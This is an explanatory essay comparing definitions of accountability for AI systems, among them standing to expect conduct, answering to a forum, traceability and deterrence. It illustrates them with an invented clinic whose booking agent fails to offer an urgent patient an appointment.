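# Definitions of accountability for AI systems: standing to expect conduct, traceability and deterrence

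## What the dispute over accountability is about

Accountability means having to answer to someone for one's conduct. Writers on politics, medicine, management and law have long used the idea, and since at least the 1990s writers on computing have applied it to software and to the organisations behind it. They disagree about how to define it. Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, cite an author who found 113 distinct conceptions of the term in a review of 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations alone. Feigenbaum, Jaggard and Wright (2020), in *Accountability in Computing*, call the concept "amorphous". The disagreement has practical consequences for AI systems, because someone who wants to make a system accountable has to know whether to write down promises, appoint a person to ask questions, build better records or set penalties.

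### One missed appointment and four complaints

In an invented case, a clinic uses an AI agent to book appointments. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks over several steps by calling tools or acting on other systems. The clinic's agent reads patients' messages, looks for free slots in the calendar and sends back offers. The software company that developed and supplies the agent is the provider. The clinic is the deployer because it uses the agent in its own operations. The agent writes an action log, a time-ordered record of its inputs, tool calls and outputs. The clinic has promised patients with urgent symptoms an appointment within 24 hours, but when a patient writes in with urgent symptoms, the agent offers her no appointment within that time.

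Four people now complain about a lack of accountability. The patient means that the clinic owed her an appointment and that she was entitled to complain when none came. *The Thing Itself Speaks*, by the computer scientists Chopra and Singh (2014), similarly defines accountability as the standing of one party, the account-taker, to expect certain conduct of another, the account-giver. The regulator who oversees the clinic means that the clinic must explain itself and accept a judgment. This is close to the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition, which *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) adopts for machine learning. Under that definition, an actor has an enforceable obligation to justify itself to a forum, which is a person or body that may question it, judge its answers and possibly punish it.

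The provider's engineer uses "accountability" to mean the ability to trace the missing offer through the log to the step and decision that produced it. A security specialist uses it to mean that whoever breaks a rule should be punished, to deter violations. Feigenbaum and colleagues concentrate on systems that punish policy violations, and present them as a complement to passwords, firewalls and other preventive measures.

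One could read the four as a division of labour. *Report on the Designing Accountable Software Systems Workshop* (Albiston, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 meeting of 78 people from universities, government and industry. Speakers there placed accountability on a timeline from prevention through violation, detection, evidence and judgment to punishment. On that timeline, the clinic makes its promise before anything goes wrong, the engineer gathers evidence, the regulator judges and a penalty may follow.

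The parties disagree when one element of accountability is missing. If someone deletes the log, the engineer will say that accountability is gone, while the patient will say that the clinic still owes her what it owed her before. If the log is complete but nobody has the authority to question the clinic, the engineer may be satisfied but the regulator will not be. If the clinic gives a full and honest explanation but faces no penalty, the security specialist will doubt that anything has happened to discourage the next failure.

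### Audit, sanction and the neighbouring terms

An audit is an examination of evidence about a system or organisation against stated criteria. Auditing supplied one of the two ancient meanings of giving an account. Cranefield and Oren, drawing on Day and Klein's historical work, trace political accountability to Athens, where elected officials had to justify their conduct before an assembly ten times a year and win a vote of confidence. Managerial accountability grew out of checking a steward's books to see whether he had kept true accounts of an estate. An AI system's action log is much more like those books than like an official's speech to the assembly. The steward's auditor had clear standards to apply, but the Athenian assembly could disagree about the standards themselves, so an official had to be persuasive as well as accurate.

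A sanction is an adverse consequence that an account-taker or forum may impose, such as a fine or the loss of a licence. *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) sets out a definition by the political scientist Lindberg under which a forum may punish an actor for refusing to explain its conduct as well as for the conduct itself. The regulator could penalise the clinic for refusing to explain the missed appointment even if the cause turned out to be innocent. Sanctions also differ from redress, which puts right the failure itself. The patient may care more about seeing a doctor than about any fine.

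Accountability overlaps with responsibility, and people often use the words interchangeably. Responsibility has a forward-looking sense, the duty to carry out a task, and a backward-looking one, a causal link to what went wrong. To show how broad the causal sense can be, Cranefield and Oren repeat an example from the public-administration scholar Dubnick, in which a bus passenger leaves a seat empty between two strangers, who get talking and later marry. The passenger is in some sense responsible for the marriage, but nobody could call him to account for it. Managers make a different distinction when they assign roles on a project. Several people may be responsible for an activity because they work on it, but exactly one is accountable because that person makes the final decision. In the clinic, a staff member who misconfigured the agent may have caused the failure, but the patient may still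 expect the clinic to answer for it.

Liability concerns who pays. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people often confuse it with responsibility, and that looking only at compensation hides other things worth knowing. Cooper and colleagues say the accountable party answers for what happened, while the liable party compensates the victim. Under strict liability, a firm pays for certain harms without any proof that it acted badly. So the provider might compensate the patient without explaining what happened, or the clinic might give a full explanation and not owe her any money.

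Transparency, the availability of information about conduct, differs from accountability, but the two are easy to confuse because people who want answers usually start by wanting information. The political scientist Fox, whose review Cranefield and Oren summarise, concluded from the empirical literature on human institutions that neither necessarily produces the other. An institution may publish what it already has on file. Making it give explanations it had not planned to give requires a further power, and imposing sanctions or compensation requires another. A clinic that put its booking records on its website would be more transparent than its rivals, but its patients might still have nobody to complain to.

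### Nissenbaum's four barriers

The worry that computers weaken accountability goes back at least to 1996, when the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that societies were handing consequential tasks to computerised systems without deciding who would answer for the results. She started from Joel Feinberg's analysis of blame, in which a person is to blame for a harm if their faulty action caused it. In her view, accountable people step forward to answer for the harms they are to blame for. She expected this to happen less and less, because people would sometimes be honestly puzzled about who was at fault and sometimes avoid the question. In 2022, Nissenbaum, Cooper and colleagues re-examined the four barriers to accountability she had identified to see how machine learning had affected them.

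The barrier of many hands makes the causes of a harm hard to see. Nissenbaum found it at several levels: no single person in a company makes all the development decisions, separate teams write separate modules, programs depend on other programs, and hardware fails in ways that are hard to tell apart from faults in the code. Machine learning involves still more people. One group frames the task and picks the data, another chooses the type of model, developers train many versions and keep the one that scores best on a measure they selected, and others monitor it in use. Many builders also start with a general-purpose model trained by a large company. If such a model does harm in a specific use, the fault may lie with the builder who adapted it or with the maker who never said clearly what it was for. The clinic's agent could easily combine a general language model from one firm, booking software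 from another and settings chosen by the clinic's own staff. Cooper and colleagues nonetheless regard tracing these harms as a technical problem that people can address, and reject the idea that the causes cannot be known.

Calling errors "bugs" hides fault, because it implies that they are natural hazards of programming and that nobody could have done better. But the errors that count as unavoidable change over time, and a new debugging tool can make it negligent to miss an error that was once excusable. Machine learning has made more errors count as unavoidable, because any statistical model makes some mistakes and its developers say so in advance. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system for detecting skin cancer with an expected accuracy of 94 per cent. As long as it performs at that level, its developers can describe each missed cancer as an error they had predicted, without explaining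 to the patient why the system missed hers.

Blaming the computer hides the people who could answer for the harm. Nissenbaum compared it to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which plays a causal role but has no intentions. Calling systems "intelligent" makes the mistake more tempting, and Cooper and colleagues object even to the well-meant phrase "accountable algorithms", since it assigns to software an obligation that people owe one another. They also describe subtler ways of deflecting blame. A company may treat a guaranteed error rate as a fact of nature, when people chose to accept that rate. Or it may blame chance, since changing the order of a model's training examples can alter how well it detects tumours. A developer can also switch between excuses, calling a single error a bug and then, if the bug draws criticism, saying that the system as a whole performs to specification.

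A company that owns a system but is not liable for it can be blamed for harm without facing consequences. Software companies claimed strong property rights in their products while disclaiming any liability for what the products did, in licence terms that most customers could not negotiate. The pattern has continued with suppliers of machine-learning systems, which have refused independent auditors by citing trade secrets, and with makers of robots and autonomous vehicles, which have shifted blame onto the human operator. Cooper and colleagues say this happened with accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot driving feature. The clinic's provider could do both, refusing to open its system to inspection and blaming the missed appointment on how the clinic's staff used it.

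The argument rests on examples, several of them hypothetical. Cooper and colleagues do not measure how often each barrier prevents anyone from answering for a harm, or whether machine learning has made such cases more common. They do offer one piece of evidence that the barriers are not inevitable. Many researchers attributed unfair discrimination by algorithms to biased training data and began designing training methods to correct for it, when they could have dismissed it as a bug or an intrinsic property of the statistics. The barrier therefore depended partly on which excuses a profession was willing to accept. Cooper and colleagues also go beyond Nissenbaum's original hope that blameworthy people would come forward, calling for lasting institutions that identify who must answer and give others the power to make them do so.

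### Three questions

The dispute is about whether accountability depends on traceability, as people concerned about the problem of many hands may conclude when they call for better records. Albiston and colleagues adopt a distinction from the legal scholar Desai and the computer scientist Kroll between technical accountability, in which software produces tamper-evident evidence of what it did, and legal accountability, in which courts and other institutions use that evidence to hold someone to account. On this view, technical accountability makes legal accountability possible. Chopra and Singh think the connection is looser, and call traceability "neither necessary nor sufficient". The patient might lose her case because the log was deleted if the first view is right, but might not if Chopra and Singh are.

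The scapegoat barrier raises the separate question of whether an AI agent can itself be the account-giver. In *Accountability as a Foundation for Requirements in Sociotechnical Systems*, Chopra and Singh allow only persons and organisations in that role, so the clinic or the provider would have to answer for the missed appointment. Cranefield and Oren ask what abilities software would need to give accounts, demand them from others and change its behaviour as a result. Their question is about taking part in the process of accountability, and one can take it seriously without thinking that a booking program deserves blame.

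The remaining question is what an audit should check. An auditor at the clinic could check whether urgent patients got appointments within the promised 24 hours, read the action log to see what the agent did, or do both. More data will not settle the choice. Participants at the workshop that Albiston and colleagues describe thought that logging everything would fail, because evidence has to be relevant and understandable to be useful. They also reported that many organisations practise "symbolic compliance", in which their conduct does not match their public claims or their own audit reports.

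## Accountability as standing to expect conduct

The patient's complaint starts from what the clinic owed her. Chopra and Singh's 2014 definition also starts from what is owed, basing accountability on standing to expect conduct. In law, standing (*locus standi*) is a recognised entitlement to bring a complaint, which a court checks before considering the complaint's merits. Chopra and Singh took the idea from political theory and health-care ethics, and criticised computer scientists for losing sight of it.

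In their 2021 revision, Chopra and Singh define accountability as the standing to call on the account-giver to explain its actions. This standing arises from a legitimate expectation about the account-giver's behaviour. For example, a patient expects a hospital to keep her records private, and if they leak she may demand an explanation and possibly a remedy. The 2014 paper already described accountable parties as ones whom others may call to account, so the revision mainly changes the emphasis. On the 2014 wording, the clinic is accountable to the patient from the moment its promise applies to her, even if she gets her appointment on time and never asks a question. The 2021 definition centres on the demand for an explanation, which the expectation justifies.

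Under both versions, the account-giver may break the expectation as long as it answers for doing so. A physician may miss a routine appointment because the hospital has called her to an urgent consultation. The patient can ask why, and may trust the physician more after hearing the reason. Chopra and Singh value this freedom because rules rarely cover every case. A clinic could instead program its calendar to block all other bookings until each urgent patient had a slot, but then its staff could not break the rule when the only doctor was ill.

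### How an expectation becomes a requirement

People expect many things of one another without being entitled to complain. Chopra and Singh imagine a group whose convention is that the last person to leave the meeting room switches off the lights. While this remains a convention, members who find the lights on may be annoyed, but they cannot call anyone to account. If the group declares the convention to be its rule, the expectation becomes an accountability requirement and the last person out must answer for the lights. The expected behaviour is the same, but the group to which they all belong has now recognised the expectation as legitimate.

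Chopra and Singh call such a body an Org. It can be a hospital, a stock exchange or a meeting group. People join by taking on a role, such as nurse or patient, and accept the requirements that come with it. An Org can itself be an account-giver or account-taker, as a hospital is in its contracts with its physicians. Members may bring complaints to the Org, which may impose sanctions. An Org that exists only in a computer system cannot coerce anybody, so its sanctions usually amount to expelling a member or passing the complaint to an Org with a wider scope.

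Recognition also separates accountability from mere reliance. Tropos, an influential method for working out what a system must do, maps which parties depend on which others. Chopra and Singh object that such a map does not show whether anyone is accountable for anything. The organiser of a meeting may depend on a colleague to attend, but the colleague is not accountable for attending without having agreed to come. Anyone who accepts the invitation is accountable, even if they privately plan to stay away. The clinic's patient likewise depends on whichever firm trained the language model inside the booking agent, but that firm has made no promise to her.

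One party must also owe the requirement to another. Singh, Ajmeri and colleagues illustrate this in *Socially Intelligent Infrastructure* with the rule that X will arrive before Y. If X commits to Z that the rule will hold, X has to come early and is accountable to Z for any failure. If Y makes the commitment, Y has to wait. If W makes it, W has to persuade X to come early or Y to wait. But if the rule is only a constraint on the system as a whole, nobody is accountable when it fails, and Z may have no recourse. "Urgent patients are seen within 24 hours" is only a constraint on the system until somebody specifies who owes it to whom.

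### The kinds of requirement

Chopra and Singh divide accountability requirements into commitments, authorisations, prohibitions and powers. They further divide commitments into practical and dialectical ones. Each requirement has an antecedent, the condition under which it applies, and a consequent, the action or state of affairs it concerns.

A practical commitment is a promise to bring about an outcome if a condition is met. A seller who offers goods at a price makes one to the buyer, and so does the clinic when it promises an appointment within 24 hours. The party making the promise is the account-giver, and the party receiving it is the account-taker.

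A dialectical commitment is a claim that the consequent is true whenever the antecedent is, and whoever makes the claim is accountable for its truth. In some hospitals, for example, a nurse who calls "Code Blue" attests that a patient has gone into cardiac arrest. If the clinic's provider states in its contract that the agent flags every message mentioning chest pain, the provider is accountable to the clinic for that statement, even if it has promised nothing about when patients will see a doctor.

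With an authorisation, the party that gives permission is the account-giver, because a permission is worth little if its holder cannot use it. A factory owner who authorises a client to visit a restricted site answers to the client if the guards turn her away. Similarly, a provider that authorises the clinic to download the agent's action log answers to the clinic if the download fails.

Under a prohibition, by contrast, the prohibited party is accountable to the party that imposed it, as an employee is to an employer for revealing confidential information. Chopra and Singh add that software can enforce an authorisation by checking each request for access, while only social means, such as sanctions, can enforce a prohibition. The clinic's access controls can keep outsiders from reading patients' messages, but they cannot stop a receptionist who is allowed to read the messages from repeating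 one to a friend.

A power is the ability to change the requirements. A purchaser with the power to cancel an order can end the commitment at will by giving notice. A radiologist may empower a junior colleague to issue diagnoses after routine examinations, but withhold that power where someone suspects a tumour. As with an authorisation, the party that grants the power must make sure it works. Suppose the clinic lets patients cancel without charge up to a day ahead. If the agent fails to process a patient's cancellation and the clinic bills her anyway, the clinic has to answer to her because the power it granted did not work.

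### The clinic's promise as a conditional commitment

Chopra and Singh (2012), in *Interaction-Oriented Software Engineering*, write a commitment as C(x, y, r, u). This means that x commits to y that if r comes to hold, x will bring about u. In this notation the clinic's promise is:

C(clinic, patient, patient reports urgent symptoms at time t, patient has an appointment starting by t + 24 hours)

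Filling in the four places forces whoever drafts the promise to settle matters that the everyday wording leaves open.

| Part | In the clinic's promise | What the drafter has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Account-giver | The clinic | Whether the provider owes anyone a similar promise |
| Account-taker | The patient who writes in | Whether a parent or carer may complain on her behalf |
| Antecedent | She reports urgent symptoms at time t | Which symptoms count as urgent, and who judges |
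| Consequent | She has an appointment starting by t + 24 hours | What happens if she turns down the slot on offer |

Until the patient writes, the clinic owes her an appointment only conditionally. Once she writes, the clinic owes it to her outright. Giving her an appointment within 24 hours discharges the commitment. Otherwise the clinic has violated it, and she may call the clinic to account. She can also release the clinic, since the party owed a commitment may give it up. A sensible drafter would probably treat her refusal of a suitable slot as a release.

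Chopra and Singh give the example of a patient, Bianca, booking an appointment with a physician, Alessia. Alessia has already committed to sending a list of free slots on request, and Bianca's request makes that commitment unconditional. Alessia replies with 14:00 and 16:00, which commits her to confirming either one if Bianca commits to turning up for it. Bianca picks 14:00, Alessia confirms, and each is now committed to the other to be there. Every message changes who owes what, and an observer can follow the changes without knowing how either party's software works. The clinic's agent failed early in an exchange like this one, because it never sent the patient a slot inside the 24 hours.

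The antecedent needs the most care. In 2021, Chopra and Singh held that both parties should be able to observe whatever a requirement mentions. By this standard, "the patient reports a symptom on the clinic's published list" is a better antecedent than "the patient has an urgent condition." Before an examination, neither the patient nor the clinic may know what is wrong with her, but she knows what she wrote and when, and the clinic has her message. Both can also see the time of any appointment.

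The clinic's promise to the patient does not bind the software provider. The clinic would need a separate commitment from the provider, for instance that the agent will offer a free slot, if there is one, when a message mentions a listed symptom. The patient would then hold the clinic to its promise, and the clinic would hold the provider to its commitment. The clinic could tell the patient that the software failed as part of its explanation, but her complaint would still be against the clinic.

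### A hospital remodelled on paper

To try the approach on a real organisation, Chopra and Singh used Abraham and Reddy's field study of patient transfers at an academic hospital with 501 beds and 50,000 emergency visits a year. The Emergency department sent patients to Neurosciences, an inpatient department, and a third department, Inpatient Access, allocated the beds. In the ideal procedure, a physician enters a transfer order in the electronic medical record. Inpatient Access then assigns a bed and pages the receiving department's charge nurse, who runs the ward during a shift. Once the ward confirms, Emergency reports on the patient's condition and arranges the move.

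Chopra and Singh list ten problems that the study found in practice. Emergency wanted to move patients on quickly, while Neurosciences put long-term treatment first. Charge nurses who disliked the bed assignments withheld information about beds or delayed discharges to avoid new admissions. Some patients arrived in Neurosciences without warning. Chopra and Singh trace many of these problems to unclear accountability, made worse by a hospital hierarchy that neglected dealings between departments. A flow chart of the procedure shows the order of the steps, but not who is accountable to whom if a physician orders a transfer and the patient never moves. Chopra and Singh wrote requirements for all ten problems.

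One of the ten concerned bed availability. Clinical departments were supposed to tell Inpatient Access when a bed came free, but often did not, for example because nurses close to a shift change wanted to avoid about an hour of cumbersome work. In 2014 Chopra and Singh proposed that the nurses commit to the hospital to update the information as soon as a bed was free. In 2021 they had the department make the commitment instead. The department, Neurosciences, is the account-giver and the hospital is the account-taker. The antecedent is that a bed comes free, and the consequent is that Neurosciences updates the information.

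The change of account-giver matters because a tired nurse can only do the work or leave it, while a department can move the task to another hour or person. In the 2021 version, the hospital also empowers employees to decline assignments beyond their capacity. If the hospital also wants a penalty, it can add a requirement that commits it to demoting a charge nurse who fails to mark a clean bed as available.

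This remedy has two weaknesses. The hospital can detect a late update only if it learns from another source when the bed came free, and the nurses usually know first. Inpatient Access needs the information to do its job but is not the account-taker, so it would have to persuade the hospital to complain, although Chopra and Singh describe their requirements as relations between peers.

The medical record software also did not alert charge nurses when a physician entered a transfer order. Nurses had to keep checking their patients' status, and some learned of an order only when Inpatient Access told them a bed was ready. Chopra and Singh have the IT Operator, which configures and manages the software, commit to the hospital to notify the departments concerned when a physician enters a transfer order. The operator must then set up the software to send the notices. They place the duty on the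 operator because they hold that a person or organisation is accountable for whatever software seems to do. The clinic could likewise agree with the provider of its booking agent which offers the agent must make, and let the provider decide how.

Chopra and Singh did this remodelling on paper, using other researchers' published observations. They ran no trial and did not measure whether delays changed. They acknowledge that nobody can force autonomous parties to meet the requirements. Their claim, which still needs testing, is only that writing the requirements down makes people more aware of what they expect of one another and helps in analysing what goes wrong.

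Another reason for caution is that Chopra and Singh drew different requirements from the same ten problems in the two versions. For instance, inpatient departments complained that patients came from Emergency with incomplete lab work. In the 2014 version, Emergency committed to giving the receiving departments a complete patient report, while in the 2021 version it committed to the patient to complete the lab work. Either requirement could be reasonable. The notation makes the choice precise, but someone still has to decide what each party owes and to whom.

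### Darwall's foot and Radzik's thin account of standing

In a 2006 book, the philosopher Stephen Darwall explained what gives one person's demand authority over another. Schaab's *Kant and the Second Person* retells his example with names. Arnold is standing on Bella's foot. Someone might tell Arnold that Bella is in pain and that pain is bad, which would give anyone who could relieve the pain a reason to do so. But Bella can also demand that he move. Her demand presupposes that she has the authority to make it, and it gives Arnold a reason that would not exist without that authority. If he accepts that she may demand this, he also has to accept that she may complain if he doesn't move.

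Darwall calls such reasons second-personal, because one person addresses them to another. He ties them to accountability by arguing that a person has an obligation exactly when others could legitimately hold her accountable for failing, without excuse, to meet it. They can do so without punishing her, since blame and resentment implicitly call for a response. Darwall contrasts blame and resentment with threats and inducements, a distinction that matters for theories of deterrence.

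The clinic's patient is in much the same position as Bella, though Chopra and Singh cite other sources. The patient could point out that it is bad for a sick person to wait, which is a reason for any doctor in town to see her. If she says instead that the clinic owes her an appointment, she gives a reason that applies only to the clinic and that she has the authority to press.

Darwall gives this authority to persons as such. Radzik (2011), in *On Minding Your Own Business*, objects that Darwall's theory would entitle every person to sanction every wrongdoer for every misdeed, and defends principles for identifying who has the standing to do so. Chopra and Singh avoid this objection by naming an account-taker in each requirement, but this leaves out some people with a reasonable interest. For example, the next patient in the queue may badly want to know whether the clinic keeps its promises,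 but she has no standing to complain about somebody else's missed appointment.

Critics also object to the notion of standing itself. Radzik (2024), in *Privacy and the Standing to Hold Responsible*, reports their complaint that the philosophers who borrowed the word from law have never made its meaning clear, and some of these critics want to drop it. Part of the difficulty is that standing seems to play different roles in different practices. Fritz and Miller, in *A Standing Asymmetry Between Blame and Forgiveness*, point out that a person who lacks standing can still succeed in blaming someone, but cannot succeed in forgiving him. A stranger who reads about the clinic can blame it, and the blame may sting, but the stranger cannot forgive the clinic on the patient's behalf.

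Radzik (2023), in *Standing and Accountability*, replies to the critics with a deliberately minimal account. Radzik defines standing as eligibility to perform an action such as blaming, forgiving or apologising, regardless of how well one performs it. So the patient is entitled to complain even if they do it rudely, and courtesy does not give a stranger the same entitlement. The account is clear enough to be useful and fits the clinic's case well. It leaves open where eligibility comes from and whether a practice distributes it fairly, which Radzik lists among the questions for a fuller analysis.

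Another open question is how a person can lose standing. Philosophers often hold that a person may not blame others for a fault she shares, a wrong she helped bring about, or something that is none of her business, though they disagree about whether all three conditions should count. A patient who had skipped her own last two appointments might seem hypocritical for resenting a missed one. Under Chopra and Singh's definition, she could still call the clinic to account, unless it had promised urgent appointments only to patients who keep their bookings.

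### Answerability in Hohfeld's terms

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, apply the idea of standing to AI agents. Because approving each step of an agent that handles dozens of items an hour would remove the benefit of having one, they want the person in charge to write a "normative agenda" beforehand. This document sets out what the agent is for, what it may do, which considerations it should weigh and when it must hand control back. The person in charge later inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda.

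Baum and colleagues use a running example in which the leader of a research group has an AI secretary that answers her mail and declines meetings. Each refusal looks reasonable, but over a week the refusals fall disproportionately on students who need supervision. The leader must answer to those students. Drawing on earlier work by Kiener, Baum and colleagues explain what this means using the jurist Wesley Hohfeld's vocabulary.

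Hohfeld arranged legal positions in pairs, with one position held by each of two parties. A claim is paired with a duty, so if the patient has a claim to an appointment, the clinic has a duty to provide it. A power is paired with a liability, meaning that if one party can change another's legal position, the other is liable to that change. Liability in this sense does not mean owing compensation. On this analysis, someone is answerable if they are liable to a demand for justification. The neglected student holds the corresponding power, because her demand for a justification obliges the group leader to respond.

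These pairs also clarify the difference between Chopra and Singh's two definitions. The 2014 wording describes something like a claim, the patient's entitlement to the conduct itself, while the 2021 wording describes a power to oblige the clinic to explain. A health regulator may have the power to demand an explanation of the missed appointment, although nobody owed the regulator an appointment. The patient has both the claim and the power, because the clinic's failure to give her what it owed entitles her to ask for an explanation.

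Baum and colleagues hold that who has this power depends on the setting in which an agent works, especially on whose interests the agenda should protect. The student keeps the power even if the group leader cannot reconstruct how the agent weighed her request. She also keeps it if the leader did nothing wrong, because the leader took on the job of guarding against this type of harm and had the chance to take precautions.

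The clinic can owe an answer without deserving blame. It might justify the missed appointment by showing that its doctors had spent the whole day on more serious emergencies. It might admit a failure but offer an excuse, such as a fault in the agent that nobody could reasonably have expected it to find. It might also deny that the agent caused the delay, or argue that its role did not require it to prevent the harm. If it can do none of these things, it can acknowledge the failure and apologise.

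Baum and colleagues call a system inspectable if the person in charge can compare its conduct with the agenda. They do not think this is enough for the people affected. Those people also need someone to recognise their standing, and they need the resources to use it. The analysis is a philosophical argument with no empirical test, and it covers only a single human overseer. Baum and colleagues say it would need further work before it covered an institution such as the clinic.

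### Who decides which expectations are legitimate

All of these accounts need a way to tell legitimate expectations from illegitimate ones. In 2014, Chopra and Singh described an Org's main task as systematising its members' requirements, and in 2021 they added that an Org makes those requirements legitimate. This is worrying in the clinic's case, because the clinic is both the Org that its patients join and the account-giver, and it also wrote the promise. If it changes the promise from 24 hours to 72, then on a strict reading a patient who expects to see a doctor the next day no longer has a legitimate expectation, and the clinic has improved its record by promising less.

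Chopra and Singh (2018), in *Sociotechnical Systems and Ethics in the Large*, describe a governance process in which stakeholders set norms together, check conduct against them and revise them when the results conflict with the stakeholders' values. They illustrate it with Bostrom and Yudkowsky's story of a lender whose algorithm uses no racial criterion but turns down creditworthy black applicants. In Chopra and Singh's version, a regulator calls the lender to account and clears it after finding no negligence and no breach of the fair-lending rules. The regulator may then propose changing the rules to close the loophole and make lenders report their results every quarter, which could turn an expectation that the old rules did not protect into a requirement.

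Orgs can also belong to wider Orgs. The patient might take her complaint to a health authority whose standard for waiting times the clinic could not rewrite. But the same problem arises at this level, since somebody must decide which expectations the health authority ought to recognise and whom it ought to consult. Chopra and Singh accept that no level is neutral. They call a system ethical only from the point of view of a given set of values at a given time, so two systems may each be ethical by their own values and unethical by the other's.

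In the hospital case, Emergency's charge nurse did not think the department was responsible for keeping patients in good condition before a transfer. This was a dispute about whether an expectation was legitimate, and Chopra and Singh settled it themselves by committing Emergency to the patient and letting overworked staff decline assignments. They imagine that the hospital would have negotiated the terms for staff with a union or a labour board. They leave to future research how stakeholders might actually negotiate such norms.

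Darwall's theory supplies a standard that an organisation cannot set for itself. Bella's demand obligates Arnold only if it can be addressed to him from a standpoint they share, which for Darwall means that it must satisfy Kant's requirement to act only on principles that one could will as universal laws. Schaab argues that some critics misread Darwall as holding that a demand alone creates an obligation. A clinic that withdrew its promise an hour after a patient had relied on it would probably fail Darwall's test. It is much harder to see how an auditor could use the test to decide whether the right limit is 24 hours or 36.

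Baum and colleagues expect reasonable people to write different agendas for similar systems, so they want the people affected to be able to challenge those agendas. This is a useful safeguard, but it applies only after the person in charge has written the agenda.

For an auditor, the problem is manageable where the account-giver has made a public promise or the law imposes a duty. The clinic can hardly say that patients were wrong to expect what it told them to expect. The problem is much harder when the expectation is unwritten. Suppose a patient suddenly loses the sight in one eye, but the clinic does not see her that day because loss of vision is not on its list of urgent symptoms. The clinic has kept its promise, and an auditor checking that promise would find nothing wrong. The patient may be right that any clinic should have seen her that day. On Chopra and Singh's definition, though,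 she can call the clinic to account only if some Org, perhaps a health authority or a legislature, already recognises her expectation. Otherwise, she has to argue that the list should include loss of vision.

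## Accountability as answering to a forum, and whether an AI agent can answer

A patient who thinks the clinic's list should include loss of vision needs somebody who can make the clinic respond. In the regulator's sense of accountability, a forum fills this role. The best-known version of this definition comes from Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). Work on algorithmic accountability typically follows his definition, according to a literature review cited in *Designing Accountable Systems*.

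### The actor and the forum

Bovens defines an actor as accountable if it must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. He was writing about the European Union, whose critics complained of accountability deficits. People had come to use the word "accountability" for almost anything good about government, and he wanted a definition narrow enough to establish whether a given official or agency answered to anyone.

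The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can be a superior, a journalist, a parliament, a court or an audit office. Sometimes the forum has given the actor its power, as when a parliament delegates power to a minister. But a court can judge an agency to which it gave no power, and a professional association can discipline doctors it never employed. The obligation to give an account may come from law, custom or the actor's own choice, as when an organisation submits to a voluntary audit.

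Giving an account usually has three stages. The actor tells the forum what it did and, particularly after a failure, explains why. The forum then asks whether the information is adequate and whether the conduct was legitimate. Finally, it may pass judgment. The clinic, for example, would tell the regulator when the patient wrote and what the booking agent sent back, and explain why it offered her nothing within 24 hours. The regulator might ask whether anybody had tested the agent on messages like hers. It could then find that the clinic had failed, or accept that no doctor was free.

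Scholars disagree about whether accountability needs the threat of a penalty. Bovens thinks a penalty must be possible, even if the forum never imposes one, because otherwise the actor is merely providing information. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions", partly because in many countries ombudsmen, the officials who investigate complaints against public bodies, cannot formally punish anyone but are good at getting complainants redress. Forums also often approve of what they hear and may reward the actor. The consequences can be informal, such as having to explain oneself in front of television cameras, and a body other than the forum may impose them. An audit office that finds waste, for example, usually leaves it to parliament to put pressure on the minister.

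This narrow definition excludes several activities that a clinic might call accountability. Asking patients which symptoms should count as urgent is consultation, because it takes place before the conduct. Giving the agent stricter instructions is control, which doesn't require anyone to explain anything. Staff could also watch the agent's messages as it sends them, but *An Interactionist View of Accountability* confirms that accountability in this sense comes mainly afterwards, even where a forum monitors conduct as it happens. Still, Bovens expects many actors to change their policies because they anticipate a bad judgment.

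Bovens's later article *Two Concepts of Accountability* separated this mechanism from accountability as a virtue, a quality that people praise in officials and organisations. A clinic that volunteers an apology and publishes its mistakes has the virtue. Whether it is also subject to the mechanism depends on what would happen if it stopped doing so.

### Five conditions and the penalty for silence

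Lindberg (2009), in *Accountability*, thought that nearly all of the writers he reviewed agreed on five conditions, however much their definitions differed:

1. Some person or institution has to give an account.
2. The account concerns a particular domain, such as the handling of urgent requests.
3. Some other person or institution is entitled to receive it.
4. The recipient has the right to require information about decisions in that domain, and an explanation or justification of them.
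5. The recipient has the right to sanction the account-giver for failing to provide these.

The account-giver must have some discretion within the domain. Lindberg says that puppets who only extend somebody else's will cannot legitimately be held accountable, though they sometimes become scapegoats. A receptionist who has to read out whatever time the calendar shows has little to account for compared with the manager who decided how the calendar allocates slots.

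The fifth condition covers only the failure to explain. Punishing the account-giver for the conduct itself gives the recipient more leverage, but Lindberg does not count it as part of the core concept. He points to ombudsmen, who typically cannot punish officials for their decisions but can use the courts against those who refuse to supply information or reasons. Similarly, a health regulator might be unable to fine the clinic for missing its own 24-hour target. The clinic is still accountable if the regulator can fine it for refusing to say what happened. Without that power, the clinic would explain only as much as it liked.

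A clinic could therefore admit to gross carelessness, go unpunished and still have been accountable in this minimal sense. Bovens appears to require more, since his definition includes a judgment on the conduct and possible consequences after it. The difference is probably small in practice, because he counts bad publicity as a consequence and a frank admission of carelessness is likely to attract some.

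*Designing Accountable Systems* overstates another difference when it says that Bovens requires the actor to update the forum regularly while Lindberg lets the forum demand an account at any time. Bovens says that public officials will often have to report regularly, but he also describes forums that summon officials after a scandal. Anyone designing records for the clinic's agent would be safer assuming that there will be both regular reports and unscheduled demands, because a monthly report on waiting times would not help a regulator who wants to know about one patient on one afternoon.

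### A forum without a grievance, and a grievance without a forum

A forum can hold someone to account without being owed anything itself, and Lindberg warns against assuming that the people affected by a decision are the ones with the right to call the decision-maker to account. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) gives an example from Magna Carta, the 1215 charter that constrained the English king, in which this right belonged to a group of barons rather than to the person wronged. Under Clause 61, the barons were to elect twenty-five of their number to hold the king to the charter's terms. If the king wronged any man and four of the twenty-five learned of it, those four could put the complaint to him and claim immediate redress, backed by military force.

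The regulator could likewise investigate a missed appointment that the patient had forgotten about. Conversely, the patient would have standing but no forum in a country with no health regulator, where the clinic ignores complaints and the courts will not hear such a small case. Chopra and Singh would say that the clinic was accountable to her and had failed her. Bovens would have to say that nobody was holding the clinic to account and, if nobody could, that it was not accountable.

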